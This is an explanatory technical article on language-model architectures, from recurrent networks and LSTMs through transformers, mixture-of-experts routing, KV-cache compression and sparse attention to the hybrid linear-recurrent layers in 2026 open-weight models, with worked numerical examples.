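# Neural network architectures: which are likely to dominate, and what they mean for forecasting and interpretability

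## How do recurrent networks and transformers work, and why did one replace the other?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The network's architecture is how these units connect, and it determines which calculations can run in parallel, what information the network has to store, and what an outsider can inspect.

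Language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have relied on two architectures in turn. Recurrent networks, which led the field until 2017, read a text one piece at a time and carry forward a running summary. Transformers, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), process every piece of a training text at once and let each piece draw directly on any earlier one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the transformer as the dominant architecture.

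### From text to loss

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A common method, byte-pair encoding, builds its list of tokens by repeatedly merging the pair of symbols that occurs together most often. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a list of 50,257 tokens. The model works on numbers, so each token on the list has its own vector, a row of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which turns the vectors it receives into new ones. The model's parameters are all of its adjustable numbers.

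At the top of the stack the network produces one score for every token on the list. The softmax function turns the scores a₁, a₂, … into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. These are the model's predicted probabilities for the next token.

Training compares that forecast with the token that follows in a real text. The penalty, or loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Researchers often report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to guessing among ten equally likely tokens. The training program uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus, to find how the loss would change with each parameter (Lipton,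 Berkowitz and Elkan, 2015, *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*). It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process for many thousands of batches of text.

The usual measure of training effort is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions or multiplications. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at about 6N per token for a transformer with N parameters, not counting the token vectors. The forward pass through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and backpropagation takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. A model with a billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The formula doesn't show how many operations can run at the same time, which has mattered as much as the total number in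 the history of architectures.

### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

Take the sentence "The spoons in the drawer are dirty", with one token per word. A recurrent network starts with a state vector of zeros. It takes in "The", mixes that token's vector with the state, and so arrives at a new state. It does the same with "spoons", then with "in", and so on to the end. In the simplest version the state after token t is

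hₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the token's vector, W and U are matrices of weights, b is a vector of offsets and σ is a curve that squashes every entry into the range from 0 to 1. A further matrix and a softmax turn hₜ into a forecast of the next token. The same W and U serve at every step, so a fixed number of parameters can handle a text of any length.

After "drawer", the state is all the network has left of the sentence. To rank "are" above "is", it must have kept the fact that "spoons" is plural through three more tokens, one of them a singular noun. Learning to do this is hard because the training signal has to travel back through the same steps. In the one-unit example that Lipton and colleagues use, each step back multiplies the signal by the same factor. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the signal to about 0.00003 of its size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow nearly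 14,000-fold. These problems are called vanishing and exploding gradients, and vanishing gradients are the more pressing problem with squashing curves.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It adds a second vector, the cell state s, whose update is mostly plain addition:

sₜ = fₜ ⊙ sₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(sₜ)

Here ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and g holds candidate new content. The forget, input and output gates (f, i and o) are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network recomputes at each step from the current token and hₜ₋₁. The forget gate was added in 2000. Where it is close to 1, a stored number passes from step to step almost unchanged, and so does the training signal on its way back.

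Suppose one entry of the cell state stands for "the subject is plural". At "spoons" the input gate is 1 and the candidate is 0.9, so the entry becomes 0.9. Over "in the drawer" the input gate stays near 0, so the singular noun barely changes the entry, and the forget gate stays near 0.98, which leaves 0.9 × 0.98³, or about 0.85. The output gate then rises from near 0 to 1, and the network uses tanh(0.85), about 0.69, to predict the verb. Real LSTMs are seldom this tidy, though some do have units that track grammatical number, as Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024) recall in *xLSTM*, a proposal for a modernised LSTM.

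That paper, which Hochreiter co-wrote, acknowledges the old design's faults. An LSTM has trouble overwriting a stored value when a better one comes along. Pöppel and colleagues show this with a task in which the network scans a sequence for the vector most similar to a given one and must report the number attached to it. An LSTM also has limited storage, because everything it has read must fit into a state of fixed size, and they attribute its weak predictions of rare tokens to this limit.

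A recurrent network is also slow to train. The gates at step t depend on the previous state, hₜ₋₁, so even though the whole text is available during training, the program cannot compute the state after token 500 until it has the state after token 499. If the update were purely linear, the steps could be grouped in any way without changing the result, so a machine could combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and finish n steps in about log₂ n rounds. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a classical recurrent network cannot use this trick because it applies a nonlinear function between steps, which prevents the regrouping.

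Recurrent networks also make poor use of graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU is fast because thousands of arithmetic circuits work at once, ideally on large matrix multiplications. Each recurrent step is a small multiplication that leaves many circuits idle. Its results are spread across the chip's processors, and in a straightforward implementation they have to go out to main memory and back before the next step can begin. Engineers can fill the idle circuits by training on many texts at once, but Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that memory limits this for long texts, where it would help most.

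### Inside a transformer

A transformer has no running state. Every token keeps a vector of its own at every layer, and tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. At each position, three learned matrices turn the vector into a query, a key and a value. One can think of the query as a description of the information that would be useful at this position, the key as a label for the information that the position holds, and the value as the information itself. The formula is

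Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, computed by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

A three-token example shows how the formula works. The text so far is "The spoons there", and the next token should be "are". The model predicts the next token from the last position, so we need only the query for "there". In this example, that query is (2, 0, 1, 0), which has four components, so √dₖ is 2.

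| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| spoons | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| there | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 4) |

The output is the weighted sum of the values, about (6.7, 1.1). If the first number represents "plural subject", the last position has received that information from "spoons" in one step. If there were 500 other tokens in between, the calculation would be the same, except that the weight would be divided among 500 more rows.

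Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing too large. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores make the softmax put almost all the weight on one token, so the model learns very little during training. The 2017 model ran eight of these attention operations, called "heads", in parallel in each layer. Each head had its own small queries, keys and values, so one could capture grammar while another captured a different kind of relationship. Because the formula doesn't depend on word order, the model also added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector to mark its position.

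Transformers also train quickly because they can predict the next token at every position in a single pass. This requires a mask to block access to later tokens. At the position of "spoons", for example, the model must predict "there", so it can't have access to that token. The mask sets the attention scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. A text of 1,024 tokens, the length that Kaplan and colleagues mostly used, therefore yields 1,024 training examples at once. When writing new text, a transformer still produces one token at a time, as an LSTM does, because each token depends on the ones before it.

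After attention, each position's vector goes through a feed-forward block on its own:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the 2017 model, W₁ widened the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, the max function set the negative ones to zero, and W₂ narrowed the result back to 512. The feed-forward blocks hold most of the parameters. In the standard proportions Kaplan and colleagues give, a layer of width d has 4d² parameters in its attention and 8d² in its feed-forward block. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly moves and combines information between positions, while the feed-forward blocks transform it and often supply stored facts.

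Neither block replaces the vector that it works on. Each adds its output to it. The vector at a given position after ℓ layers is therefore the original token vector plus everything that the blocks below have added:

h_ℓ = h₀ + Σₖ₌₁…ℓ (attention output of layer k + feed-forward output of layer k)

This running sum is called the residual stream. (The equation leaves out some rescaling between blocks.) Transformers have been comparatively easy to analyze, in large part because a researcher can split this sum into the contributions of individual blocks.

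As a transformer generates text, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, because no position draws on a later one. The software therefore stores them in a KV cache and rereads them for each new token. This cache grows with every token, whereas an LSTM carries the same few thousand numbers however long the text is. In a plain transformer with 32 layers of width 4,096, at two bytes per number, the cache takes 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about half a megabyte, per token. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 52 gigabytes.

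Computation also grows faster than the text, because attention compares every position with every earlier one. A text twice as long needs four times as many scores. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that the ratio of the work that depends on length to the rest is n/(12d), where n is the length in tokens and d is the model's width. At a width of 4,096, the two are equal at about 49,000 tokens, and at a million tokens the scores take about twenty times as much computation as everything else. This growth mattered little in 2017, when translation systems worked sentence by sentence.

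### Why the transformer won

The first evidence came from machine translation. Vaswani and colleagues tested their design on two standard tasks and measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. They also estimated the training compute of each competing system. The table gives some of their figures. GNMT was Google's LSTM-based system. ConvS2S was a convolutional network, which builds its representation of a sentence from small overlapping windows.

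| Model | English–German BLEU | FLOPs | English–French BLEU | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, single model | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT, several models combined | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S, single model | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

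The base transformer beat every earlier system at English-to-German translation, with a seventh of the compute of a single GNMT model. It lost to all of these rivals at English-to-French, where the big transformer beat them with a sixth of GNMT's compute. Training on a single machine with eight GPUs took 12 hours for the base model and three and a half days for the big one.

"Attention Is All You Need" gives two reasons for preferring attention besides the total amount of computation. First, a recurrent layer needs n sequential steps to process n tokens, while an attention layer needs a constant number. Second, information from the first word in a recurrent network has to survive n updates to reach the last, whereas attention connects any two positions directly. Training signals take the same paths in reverse, so short paths make relations between distant words easier to learn.

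Three years later, Kaplan and colleagues tested whether that second property mattered in practice. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, with the same context of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with equal parameter counts. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the beginning of the context, but worse on later ones. Because the comparison leaves out training speed, it is fairly clean evidence that attention made better use of the earlier text.

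Transformers in that study also improved smoothly over several orders of magnitude as the researchers added parameters and data, and the network's proportions hardly mattered if the total number of parameters stayed the same. Adding layers has improved LSTMs less reliably. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which measures the gap in training efficiency between the two designs, found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a one-layer LSTM at every size tested.

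Transformers then succeeded outside language. Quanta Magazine's 2022 article *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* describes how researchers cut images into small squares, treated the squares as tokens, and classified images with over 90% accuracy using an almost unchanged transformer. However, such a model needed more computation in its first phase of training before it overtook conventional networks.

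### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) gives a less flattering account in *The Hardware Lottery*, arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its day, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplications they needed, and the field took some three decades to accept deep networks as promising. GPUs, which manufacturers had built for video games, changed this. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to pick out cats in images. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

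Hooker's example of a design that hardware may have held back is the capsule network, which was meant to make image recognition cope better with rotated objects. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. By the essay's figures, a new generation of chips cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers preferred to serve methods that already had customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers: chip designers optimise for them, researchers then find other designs slow, and one that might be better in the long run is never properly tested.

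The transformer's origins lend this some support. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot-product attention over another kind with similar theoretical complexity because it could use highly optimised code for matrix multiplication. Hooker concedes that the general claim is hard to test, since nobody can rerun history with other chips. But a few experiments come close to such a test.

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) separated the effect of the transformer's architecture from that of the training techniques introduced with it. Their team at Google, which included two of the transformer's inventors, applied these techniques to a recurrent network. The upgraded network beat the transformer on the same two translation tasks, and combinations of the two designs did better still. So a good part of the margin in the table above came from technique. At least on single sentences,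 recurrent networks were still competitive in quality a year after the transformer was introduced.

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) addressed the speed handicap in *ParaRNN*. Their method treats the states at all L positions as unknowns in one system of equations. It starts from a guess at every state, replaces the nonlinear update with a linear approximation around that guess, and solves the resulting linear problem in about log₂ L parallel rounds. It then repeats this from the improved guess. Three repetitions were enough in all their cases, and the method ran up to 665 times as fast as applying the network step by step. The group, at Apple, used it to train adapted versions of the LSTM and the simpler GRU with 7 billion parameters, which reached perplexity comparable to that of transformers of similar size.

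This looks like strong evidence for the lottery, because the old design catches up once the handicap is removed. But the design that caught up had been adapted. To keep the algebra manageable, Danieli and colleagues had to simplify how the entries of the state influence one another from step to step. Mishra and colleagues object that this gives up much of what a nonlinear recurrent network can express, and that nobody knows in advance how many repetitions a new design will need. In September 2026, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* still described general nonlinear recurrent networks as usually having to be trained token by token.

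Perplexity also understates the weakness of a fixed state, because most tokens depend on nearby text. Networks with a fixed state have more trouble retrieving a particular fact from far back, and the gap there is large. In experiments by Mishra and colleagues, classical-style recurrent networks trailed modern linear recurrent layers by about 20 points on retrieval tasks, and the linear layers in turn trail transformers. They attribute the deficit to the size of the state. Hardware also limits that size, because a classical network's weight matrix grows with the square of the state's length and soon exceeds the chip's fast memory. Even a larger state would only summarize the earlier text, whereas a transformer's KV cache keeps an entry for every token.

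The hardware lottery, in which architectures succeed because they suit the available chips, explains why LSTMs stopped growing better than it explains why attention replaced them. Convolutional networks also train in parallel and had been the showpiece of GPU computing since 2012, yet ConvS2S did worse than the base transformer at translating into German while using three times the compute. The more lasting lesson of the hardware lottery is that any successor must also train efficiently on the available chips. In the xLSTM family, for example, one of the two layer types is still recurrent but trains in parallel because it drops the connections from one hidden state to the next, and *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports lower loss than transformers for the same compute.

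### What parallelism costs

A transformer with 48 layers applies 96 blocks in sequence to produce a token, whether the text before it has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. An LSTM that reads a hundred thousand tokens performs a hundred thousand updates, each of which depends on the one before. The transformer does far more work in total, but its longest chain of dependent steps has a fixed length.

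In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove that a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if the precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, an assumption that is generous by practical standards. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, a given number of its inputs are 1. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) later strengthened the bound by allowing far higher precision.

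In a shell game, a long list of moves rearranges a row of five cups, and the task is to tell where each cup ends up. A nonlinear recurrent network can keep the current order in its state and update it at every move. Most complexity theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can solve this task for lists of every length, although no one has proved it. Mishra and colleagues note that following a chess game from its moves or working out what a program does is at least as hard.

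Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture that parallelises as well as the transformer will have similar limits. If so, the feature that made training on huge datasets possible is also a built-in weakness. They mention that the limits might instead help by narrowing what a network can learn to something useful, but say they have no evidence for this.

The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to. It concerns exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, and a large transformer may handle every input a user would type. It also covers only a single pass through the network, so the proof no longer applies once a model can read its own earlier output, which is how people now use these models on hard problems. A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Each token goes back in as input, so the model can take a result from its top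 layer and process it again from the bottom. The KV cache doesn't allow this, because each layer reads only what the layer below it computed at earlier positions. A standard transformer therefore has to write out tokens when its reasoning needs more sequential steps than its layers provide.

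## What has changed inside the transformer since 2017?

The leading open models of 2026 still stack layers of attention and feed-forward blocks, as the transformer did in 2017. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, says that its models "retain the Transformer" and lists the parts that were upgraded.

Some of the changes are small. Models now usually mark each token's position by rotating the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, rather than by adding sines and cosines. The dot product of a query and a key therefore depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Two other changes have a much larger effect on cost. Mixtures of experts have replaced the single feed-forward block, and attention now stores and reads much less data.

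Long sessions are the main reason for the changes to attention. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task by calling tools, adds each tool's output to its context, so it reads far more text than it writes. During the prefill phase, the model processes new input in parallel and fills the KV cache. During decoding, it writes one token at a time and rereads the cache for each. An operator who keeps the cache between rounds can skip prefill for everything except the new text. Prices reflect this saving. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, at $3.00 per million input tokens when the text is new and $0.30 when it is already in the cache. But the operator has to store the caches. DeepSeek keeps the long-range part for at least 72 hours, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) argues that computation, storage and data transfer together are now the main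 obstacle to cheaper service.

### Mixture of experts

The original feed-forward block applies all its parameters to every token. A mixture of experts replaces it with many smaller feed-forward blocks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, has 385 experts in each of its 40 layers. Every token passes through one shared expert and six of the other 384, which are called routed experts.

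When a token's vector x arrives, a small component called the router compares it with a learned vector for each routed expert and computes a score for each. It keeps the six highest scores, a step known as top-k selection. The chosen experts process x, and the layer adds up their outputs:

y = E_shared(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

The sum runs over the six chosen experts, and the weight gᵢ comes from expert i's score. The result is added to the residual stream, as the output of an ordinary feed-forward block would be. Each layer has its own router and experts, so each token goes through 40 separate selections. The experts come to specialise during training, without engineers assigning them subjects.

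Each expert in the model consists of three matrices of 5,120 by 2,304 numbers, or about 35 million parameters. Together, the experts in all layers hold about 545 billion of the backbone's 552 billion parameters. Each token passes through seven experts per layer, which comes to 9.9 billion parameters across all layers. Attention and the remaining parts bring the active total to 16 billion, so writing a token takes about a thirty-fifth of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would need.

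The model still has to keep every expert in memory, because the next token may need any of them. TrustList's *Ergo*, a directory entry on the model Amazon released in December 2026, lists 55 billion active parameters out of 1.1 trillion, and a download of 2.22 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. This design suits a company serving many users at once from a large cluster much better than someone with a single GPU.

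Routers also tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it still more, while other experts stay untrained and the GPUs that hold them sit idle. One remedy is to add a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss, but the penalty competes with the aim of predicting text. DeepSeek mainly relies on a bias for each expert, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts but not when weighting their outputs. After each training step, the bias falls by 0.001 if the expert was overloaded and rises by 0.001 if it was underused.

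Suppose four experts score 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 and the router picks two. Without biases, it picks the first and third. If the first expert's bias has fallen to −0.35 and the fourth's has risen to 0.2, the adjusted scores are 0.55, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, so the token goes to the third and fourth. Their weights still come from the original scores of 0.6 and 0.5. V4.1-Flash keeps separate biases for text and images because the total load can be even across experts while one expert receives far too much of either type.

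Routing can also destabilise training. While training V4, DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden jumps in the loss. They traced these to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Capping the values worked, and so did selecting experts with a slightly older copy of the network's parameters, a method the training software switches on only after a jump. The engineers say they don't fully understand why these fixes work.

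### Shrinking the KV cache

Experts leave the KV cache as large as before, because only attention writes to it. The plain transformer in the previous section, with 32 layers of width 4,096 and two bytes per number, needs half a megabyte of cache per token. At 32,000 tokens, roughly a short book, that is

2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 × 32,000 bytes ≈ 16.8 gigabytes

for a single conversation. The 4,096 numbers in each key and each value belong to 32 attention heads with 128 numbers apiece.

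In grouped-query attention, each head has its own queries but shares keys and values with the other heads in its group. With 32 heads in eight groups of four, the key-value cache is a quarter of the size it would be if every head had its own keys and values. Heads in the same group can still attend to different positions, but they can no longer use different keys or values to represent the same position.

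Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compresses the keys and values instead. For each token, a layer stores one short vector c that all the heads share, and learned matrices expand c into each head's key and value. If U is the matrix that produces a head's key, the score for a query q is q · (Uc), which equals (Uᵀq) · c, so the software can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors without expanding them. Rotating the keys by position would prevent this shortcut, so the layer stores a few extra numbers for position separately. The table assumes 512 numbers for c and 64 for position.

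| Form of attention | Numbers stored per token in each layer | Cache at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for 32 heads | 8,192 | 16.8 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2,048 | 4.2 GB |
| Multi-head latent | 576 | 1.2 GB |

Other developers have adopted latent attention. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model that combines it with a gate on each head's output.

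### Reading less of the text

Researchers spent years looking for forms of attention that process less of the input. The essayist Gwern catalogued dozens of proposals and concluded in mid-2023 that none had displaced the standard transformer outside a few niches. That conclusion is now out of date, as the table of 2026 models below includes several kinds of attention that need less computation.

The simplest kind is sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Trinity Large, a model from the American start-up Arcee AI, uses a window of 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). The same arrangement in the 32-layer example would cut the grouped-query cache at 32,000 tokens from 4.2 to about 1.5 gigabytes, because 24 of the layers would store only 4,096 tokens each. Information from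 older text can still reach a token indirectly, because the tokens in its window have drawn on text further back. DeepSeek's engineers note that this indirect access reaches much less far in practice than in theory, which is a good reason to keep some layers with access to the whole text.

A window discards tokens by age. DeepSeek's sparse attention selects them by relevance, with a small scoring component called an indexer. For the current token t and each earlier entry s, the indexer computes

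I(t, s) = Σₕ wₜ,ₕ · max(0, qₜ,ₕ · kₛ)

where the q's and k's are short queries and keys that serve only this purpose, and w sets how much each of the indexer's heads counts. The layer then runs ordinary attention on the entries with the highest scores. In V4.1-Flash it takes the top 512, plus a window of the last 128 tokens. With a million tokens of context, a layer in the upper half of the network therefore attends to 640 entries.

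The indexer still has to score every entry, so computation still grows quadratically, though scoring an entry takes less arithmetic than attending to it. V4.1-Flash reduces this work in the upper half of the network, where the first indexer scans every entry and lists up to 16,384 candidates, and later indexers search only that list. DeepSeek's engineers calculate that going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million raises the arithmetic per new token by only a quarter.

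DeepSeek also merges neighbouring tokens into single cache entries and lets layers reuse one another's caches. V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes of long-range cache per token. Only four of its 40 layers write long-range entries, and three of those merge tokens in pairs, so the model stores 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 288 bytes for 512 four-bit numbers and their scaling factors, plus 68 bytes for its indexer key, so 2.5 entries take 890 bytes. The cache for 32,000 tokens takes 28 megabytes. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much, or about 12 gigabytes.

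In the most radical change, the upper 20 layers compute their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens skip the upper half of the model. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating text.

DeepSeek reports that these changes to attention reduce quality very little, and V4.1-Flash does better overall than its predecessor, V4-Flash. But V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many parameters and a new training corpus, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the attention design. A model can also succeed without these more efficient forms of attention. MiniMax M2.5, released in February 2026, uses plain grouped-query attention in every layer, and according to Raschka it was far more popular than GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

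### A less simple residual stream

Engineers have begun to alter the residual stream as well. DeepSeek's recent models carry four parallel streams. Before each block, weights that the model computes afresh for every token combine the four into one input. Afterwards, the model mixes the streams with one another and adds the block's output to each in varying amounts:

X_ℓ₊₁ = B X_ℓ + C F(A X_ℓ)

X holds the four streams, F is the block, and A, B and C contain the weights. An earlier version of the idea often became unstable in deep networks. DeepSeek fixed this by requiring the entries of B to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one, which stops repeated mixing from amplifying the signal. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes a different mechanism in Kimi K3, where layers read earlier layers' residual streams through an attention score. In both cases, researchers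 can no longer treat the vector at a given layer as the plain sum of what the blocks below have added.

### The open models of 2026, and the closed ones

The table covers some of the main open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The figures for Kimi K3 come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, and from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*. "Linear recurrent" layers, which the next section explains, keep a fixed-size state instead of a KV cache. Dashes mark details that the source in the last column doesn't give.

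| Model | Parameters, total / active | Attention | Routed experts per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April) | 1.6T / 49B | Compressed sparse layers alternating with more heavily compressed ones | 6 of 384, plus 1 shared | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September) | 552B / 16B | Compressed sparse, with a 128-token window | 6 of 384, plus 1 shared | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
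| Kimi K3 (July) | 2.8T / 104B | 69 linear recurrent layers, 24 latent-attention layers | 16 of 896 | Moonshot AI; *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* |
| Qwen3.5 (February) | 397B / 17B | 45 linear recurrent layers, 15 attention layers | — | Raschka |
| GLM-5 (February) | 744B / 40B | Latent, with DeepSeek's sparse selection | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | Raschka |
| MiniMax M2.5 (February) | 230B / — | Grouped-query | — | Raschka |
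| Trinity Large (January) | 400B / 13B | Sliding window in three of four layers | — | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (December) | 1.1T / 55B | — | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | TrustList |

Some of these models already have successors. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that it is the same model as its predecessor, with more training after the initial phase. GLM has reached version 5.3.

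The models with both parameter counts in the table use roughly 3 to 5% of their parameters for each token. They differ much more in how they handle attention. Kimi and Qwen have replaced most of their attention layers, while DeepSeek and GLM have kept attention in every layer and made it more efficient.

The agreement on experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers copy one another. Raschka traces both Kimi K2.5 and Mistral's previous large model to the design of DeepSeek-V3, and GLM-5 adopted two of DeepSeek's attention methods. GLM-5 has fewer layers than its predecessor, 78 against 92, though it has twice as many parameters. Raschka guesses that its developer, Z.ai, wanted faster answers, since layers have to run one after another, while the work within a wider layer can run in parallel across a chip.

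All of this evidence comes from models whose developers published their designs. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the architecture of their leading models, and the newsletter writer boringbot, in *DeepSeek V4 architecture deep dive*, finds no closed-source equivalent to DeepSeek's openness. Outsiders can compare results, but these are mixed. In tests that Amazon (2026) ran for the launch of Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. On software tasks that Amazon had kept private, Kimi scored 58.6, Claude 85.3 and GPT-6 Astra 80.8. Better training could explain the closed models' lead on the private tasks just as well as a different architecture could.

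## Why are recurrent layers returning alongside attention?

About three quarters of the layers in Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 are recurrent, and the rest use attention. Models that mix the two, called hybrids, were originally designed to save memory, because only the attention layers need a KV cache. Some researchers now argue that hybrids can also compute things that neither kind of layer can compute alone. Both arguments are about recurrent layers that work quite differently from an LSTM.

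### Storing values under keys

A linear recurrent layer is easiest to understand as attention without the softmax. Each token still has a query q, a key k and a value v. The output at a position is then the sum of all values so far, each multiplied by the dot product of its key and the current query. The layer can compute this sum without keeping the individual keys and values. It adds the products of values and keys into one matrix, S, and multiplies that matrix by the query:

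Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

If a key has length 1, multiplying vkᵀ by k gives back v. The matrix therefore acts as a table of values stored under keys, and it stays the same size however many tokens the layer processes.

This plain version never deletes stored pairs. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) explain in *Gated Delta Networks* that the matrix can hold only as many pairs without interference as a key has entries, because at most that many keys can be at right angles to one another. Beyond that number, reading one value also retrieves parts of others.

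Mamba-2, a widely used linear recurrent layer, deals with this by forgetting. Before each write it multiplies the whole state by αₜ, a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current token. The layer can thus preserve its state through one passage and clear it when the subject changes, but it has to fade every stored value by the same proportion. Another design, DeltaNet, erases only what is stored under the current key, and so can't clear the table quickly. Gated DeltaNet combines the two:

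Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜkₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The number βₜ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value the new one replaces.

Suppose the state holds the value (4, 0) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 6) under the key (0, 1). A new token arrives with the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 8), with α = 0.9 and β = 1. Gated DeltaNet erases (4, 0), shrinks (0, 6) to (0, 5.4), and writes (2, 8) under the key (1, 0). The table compares what each layer would return for the two keys.

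| Layer | Value under (1, 0) | Value under (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | (6, 8) | (0, 6) |
| Mamba-2 | (5.6, 8) | (0, 5.4) |
| DeltaNet | (2, 8) | (0, 6) |
| Gated DeltaNet | (2, 8) | (0, 5.4) |

Mamba-2 returns a blend of the old value and the new one. Yang and colleagues hid a number in 4,000 tokens of text and tested whether models could retrieve it. A Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 56% for Mamba-2 and 19% for DeltaNet. At 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet's success rate fell to 30%.

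### Why these layers train in parallel

Unlike an LSTM's gates, the α, β, k and v of Gated DeltaNet depend only on the layer's input, so a GPU can compute them for every token at once. Each update then has the form SA + B, where A and B are already known. Two updates in a row give

(SA₁ + B₁)A₂ + B₂ = S(A₁A₂) + (B₁A₂ + B₂)

which has the same form again, so the hardware can merge steps in any grouping.

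In practice, the training program cuts the text into chunks. It processes each chunk with a few large matrix multiplications, much like masked attention, and passes only the state to the next. The erasing step made this harder because each chunk then involves a long product of matrices of the form I − βkkᵀ. Yang and colleagues adapted a compact way of writing such products from a 1985 numerical method.

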